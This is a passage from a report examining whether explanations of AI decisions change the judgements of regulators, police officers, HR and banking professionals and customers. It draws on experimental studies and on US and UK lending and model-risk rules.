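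*n* = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85

A hospital that confirms five cases a week would need 17 weeks for this check. In that time, the software would miss about 17 cases, instead of the eight or nine it would have missed with the old machines. For a disease with one confirmed case a month, the check would take seven years. The MHRA found a similar problem with Eye2Gene, a program that helps identify inherited eye diseases. There are few patients and genetic tests are often inconclusive, so its developers struggle to say what change in performance should trigger action.

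An explanation could be useful here even if it played no part in authorisation. If an auditor had confirmed that the model relied on the portable-machine marker, the regulator could have required the hospital to test the software on images from the new machines before replacing the old ones. The hospital would still need performance figures to decide whether to keep using the software, but it could collect them before any patient's diagnosis depended on how the software read those images.

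## Do explanations change the decisions of officials, lenders and financial supervisors?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations change what a medical regulator decides. The closest evidence comes from people with other public or supervisory duties, such as police officers given predictions about suspects and bank staff given recommendations about borrowers. Finance also has rules about explaining decisions to the people they affect. In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were refused, whether or not giving reasons improves anyone's decisions.

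### Police officers and their own judgement

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested explanations on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two locations for intercepting the suspects. Earlier interviews had shown which location officers would expect to be right. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to escape by motorway in a fast car. A mock AI, based on a system that the Dutch police were developing, recommended either the expected location or the other one, with or without a short reason. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

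| AI recommended | Average trust without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The location officers expected | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other location | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the AI significantly more when its recommendation matched their professional judgement (p = 0.003). Giving reasons for the recommendation made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.328), and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40, so a large effect is unlikely. Reasons seemed to help a little when the AI recommended the unexpected location, where they were most needed, but this could be due to chance.

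Selten and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't overturn officers' intuitive judgements, even with a good explanation, but they tested the effect of explanations only on trust, not on officers' choice of location. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (p = 0.045), but an officer who already meant to go to the motorway would probably both trust and follow an AI that recommended it. The experiment originally included a group with no AI recommendation, which could have shown where officers would have gone anyway. The researchers left that group out because it didn't fit their registered hypotheses.

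People who follow advice mainly when it matches their own view can still reject some bad advice, but they will miss errors that match their prejudices. Selten and colleagues cite a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants received predictions of teachers' performance. Participants did not blindly follow the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They treated a human expert's predictions in much the same way, so the problem is not limited to algorithms. The study did not test whether explanations would have made participants fairer.

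*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a policing experiment with retired officers and lay people. Explanations that combined text and visuals raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions. One participant considered the use of AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong", and explaining a single prediction could not answer that objection.

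Members of the public may be easier to persuade. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on recommendations that the police give to citizens, the second with 1,005 people. Every kind of explanation tested increased trust, including trust shown in behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a public body could gain trust by giving explanations that don't help people spot mistakes.

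### Recruiters and bankers who could see the bias

The police officers received a one-sentence justification, which gave them little chance to discover a fault in the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals a much plainer warning. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay.

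The researchers then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. About a third decided alone, a third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both.

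Both AIs showed feature attributions as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. In an example from the generic AI, the man had two pluses for his gender and the woman had two minuses for hers. The researchers also told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals still followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. When they decided alone, they tended to favour women and Germans. Their preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the AI.

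This is strong evidence that people can see a model's bias and still let it influence them, but the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because every professional who had AI advice also saw the plus and minus signs. Without the signs, the generic AI might have caused more or less discrimination. The AIs also had little influence. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so there was little room for a difference between the two AIs to appear.

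The payments also gave the professionals a reason to accept advice they knew was discriminatory. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by deciding for themselves, so a banker who noticed the minus signs beside "female" and overrode the recommendation could expect to earn less. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A rule from their employer might have changed their decisions even if a clearer explanation of the bias did not.

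### Customers who receive advice

A customer has more reason than an employee to reject bad advice, because the customer bears the cost. This applies to people who use robo-advisers, which recommend investments online. Bertrand explains in *Towards Informed Decision-making* that French insurance law requires the seller of a life-insurance contract to state why it suits the customer. The customer should then be able to notice a recommendation that plainly doesn't fit.

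*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* tested this idea with Robex, a simplified robo-adviser that explained its proposals by citing the customer's characteristics. The explanations didn't improve people's understanding or their ability to accept good proposals and reject bad ones. The more textual, conversational explanations increased trust, sometimes to users' detriment. A company could therefore give customers the kind of reasons the law requires and still leave them no better protected, or even slightly worse off.

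Few other experiments have examined such advice. Jonaityte (2026) reviewed research on transparency in robo-advice and drew conclusions only from the seven studies read in full. Explanations are easier to test on real choices in finance than in medicine. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi ran a randomised trial on the website of a leading French robo-adviser and showed some customers graphical explanations of the risk level it recommended. The trial measured whether customers accepted the recommendation, but acceptance alone can't show whether the recommendation suited them.

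The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran an online experiment, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), to test whether explanations help people detect errors in credit decisions. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data and others because its logic was flawed. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a simple list of the data used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data, but helped them challenge flawed logic. People may have missed incorrect data because a wrong figure is easier to overlook among many right ones.

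Applicants are often the only people who know that a figure is wrong. For example, a bank may be unable to tell that a missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), participants welcomed extra information about how the algorithm worked and felt more confident about disagreeing with it. Their confidence was a poor indicator of whether the explanation had helped, as in several medical experiments.

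### What a lender owes a refused applicant

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that lenders who refuse an application must give the principal reasons and accurately describe the features they considered. They do not have to say how or why a feature counted against the applicant. A notice could therefore cite a short credit history without saying how long a history would have been enough.

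In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, reminded lenders that using an opaque model does not excuse them from giving reasons for credit decisions, according to TruEra's *CFPB circular on black-box credit models*. PYMNTS describes CFPB guidance that also warned lenders against vague reasons. For example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of their spending should name the specific behaviour, not just "purchasing history".

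A hospital could reasonably switch off heat maps if it found they made no difference to its doctors' decisions. A lender can't drop its refusal notices on the same grounds, because it owes them to the applicant. The applicant may use the reasons to correct a wrong record or decide what to change before applying again. Even an applicant who can do neither has some claim to know why the lender refused.

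The duty also makes faithfulness more important, because a notice that names the wrong reasons breaks the rule even if the refusal was sound. A refused applicant can't inspect the model, whereas a doctor can check an explanation against the X-ray, so even an unfaithful one can still help.

### Two correct reasons for one refusal

Lenders that use complex models need software to work out the principal reasons. Different programs may produce different reasons, even for a very simple model. For example, a lender's score might add six points for each year of credit history and subtract one point for each 1% of the card limit in use and 40 points for each missed payment. An applicant has four years of history, uses 70% of the limit and has missed one payment.

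The software has to compare the applicant with somebody to calculate how many points each feature took off the applicant's score. One program might use the average applicant, who has seven years of credit history, uses 45% of the credit limit and has missed 0.5 payments. Another might use the average approved borrower, who has 12 years of history, uses 35% of the limit and has missed 0.2 payments.

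| Possible reason for refusal | Points lost compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average approved borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 18 | 48 |
| High use of card limit | 25 | 35 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 32 |

The first program would give high card use as the main reason and the second would give short credit history. Both calculations describe the score correctly, but they lead to different remedies. The applicant can pay down a card within months, but can only wait for a credit history to lengthen. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can also depend on the others, so programs may divide a joint effect among the features differently.

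For *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the research organisation FinRegLab tested such programs on credit models that researchers had built for the study. The programs included tools from seven companies and several open-source tools. The researchers compared the tools' answers to the same questions about the same models and tested whether each tool described the model faithfully.

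FinRegLab found that some tools could reliably identify the features that matter for regulatory purposes, even in complex models, and expressed "cautious optimism" about their use. But a lender can't assume that the tool it has bought is one of them. FinRegLab also found that researchers can evaluate such tools without already knowing the right explanation. For example, a lender could take a refused applicant's data, improve the feature that the tool identified as the reason for refusal, and check whether the score rises more than it does after a comparable improvement in another feature. Such tests would help a supervisor decide whether to accept a lender's method, but FinRegLab's study didn't evaluate the decisions of people who used the tools.

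### The 2026 changes to US lending rules

A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed Regulation B but apparently did not change refusal notices. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* lists three main changes. The rule ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, which arises when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes aimed at people of a particular race, sex or religion.

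The first change could make lenders less likely to use explanation tools to look for alternative models that discriminate less, a use described in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short paper from the FinRegLab project. Lenders now have less legal reason to search for those models, at least under this Act. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending. They describe how law and regulation have shaped lenders' own programmes for detecting discrimination. A change in liability may therefore affect what lenders test long before it affects any notice.

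Supervisors will also see fewer of the reasons for refusals. According to Steptoe's *CFPB substantially scales back Section 1071 small business lending rule*, the CFPB removed denial reasons from the data that a separate rule will require lenders to report about small-business lending from January 2028. A business may not know what to make of an odd reason for its own refusal, but a supervisor who saw the same reason in a thousand refusals would have good grounds to examine the model.

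### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors that they understand and control their models. From 2011, US supervisors set out their expectations in guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from models that are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced that guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, including the model-risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners. According to TruEra, the 2021 version of that booklet stressed that banks should be able to explain their AI models.

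The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it covers most AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI. It would therefore cover a neural network that scores loan applications, but apparently not a language model that turns the score into a written explanation, even though the explanation may be less faithful than the score.

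RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) reports that the FDIC said "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) says supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. A supervisor who finds that a bank can't explain its credit model may therefore need to identify a consequence, such as inaccurate refusal notices, before criticising the bank. The agencies also plan to ask for information about AI models, including the kinds the guidance leaves out.

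Supervisors internationally still appear to want explanations. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss the problem in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper states that supervisors usually expect firms to be able to explain their models, and probably won't trust a model whose results they can't understand. It also says that existing rules on model risk cover explainability only in general terms.

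Those statements describe what supervisors expect, and what clinicians said they wanted was a poor guide to what improved their decisions. *Quel degré de contrôle* (Bertrand, 2023), a presentation with the French financial supervisor, set out the aims of a study on what explanations do for regulators and internal auditors of models that detect money laundering. Auditing such models is much closer to a regulator's work than anything tested on police officers or customers.

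### From single cases to a whole product

The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows why results from single cases may not apply to regulators. The professionals knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality, but they could only accept or reject its recommendations one pair at a time. A regulator with the same information could make the developer remove both features from the model. The fair AI differed from the generic one in not using these features, and professionals who used it no longer favoured either gender. So an explanation might protect applicants if a regulator could act on it, even though it did not protect them when given to recruiters and bankers.

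The regulator would have to weigh the loss of accuracy, because removing the features reduced the banking model's estimated accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Removing them also wouldn't correct the professionals' own prejudices, since the fair AI did not reduce their bias over nationality.

A regulator can also look for discrimination without an explanation, by comparing approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 500 men and 50% of 500 women. If the true approval rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 700 such samples. A loan officer who sees one application at a time could easily miss it. The approval rates would not show whether the model used gender or something that differs between the groups, such as income. A feature attribution could suggest which, and the regulator could check by changing only the gender on the same applications and rerunning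 the model.

The police experiment may apply better to regulators. Like the officers, a regulator who already believes that a product is sound could give more trust to whatever supports that belief, and would then do little to question a sensible-looking explanation. Regulators have more time than officers pursuing a robber and often work in teams, which may help, but colleagues with the same training may share the same expectations. Regulators' incentives also differ from those of the recruiters and bankers, who could have earned more by following a biased but accurate model. A regulator has a duty to stop discrimination and may face public criticism for missing it.
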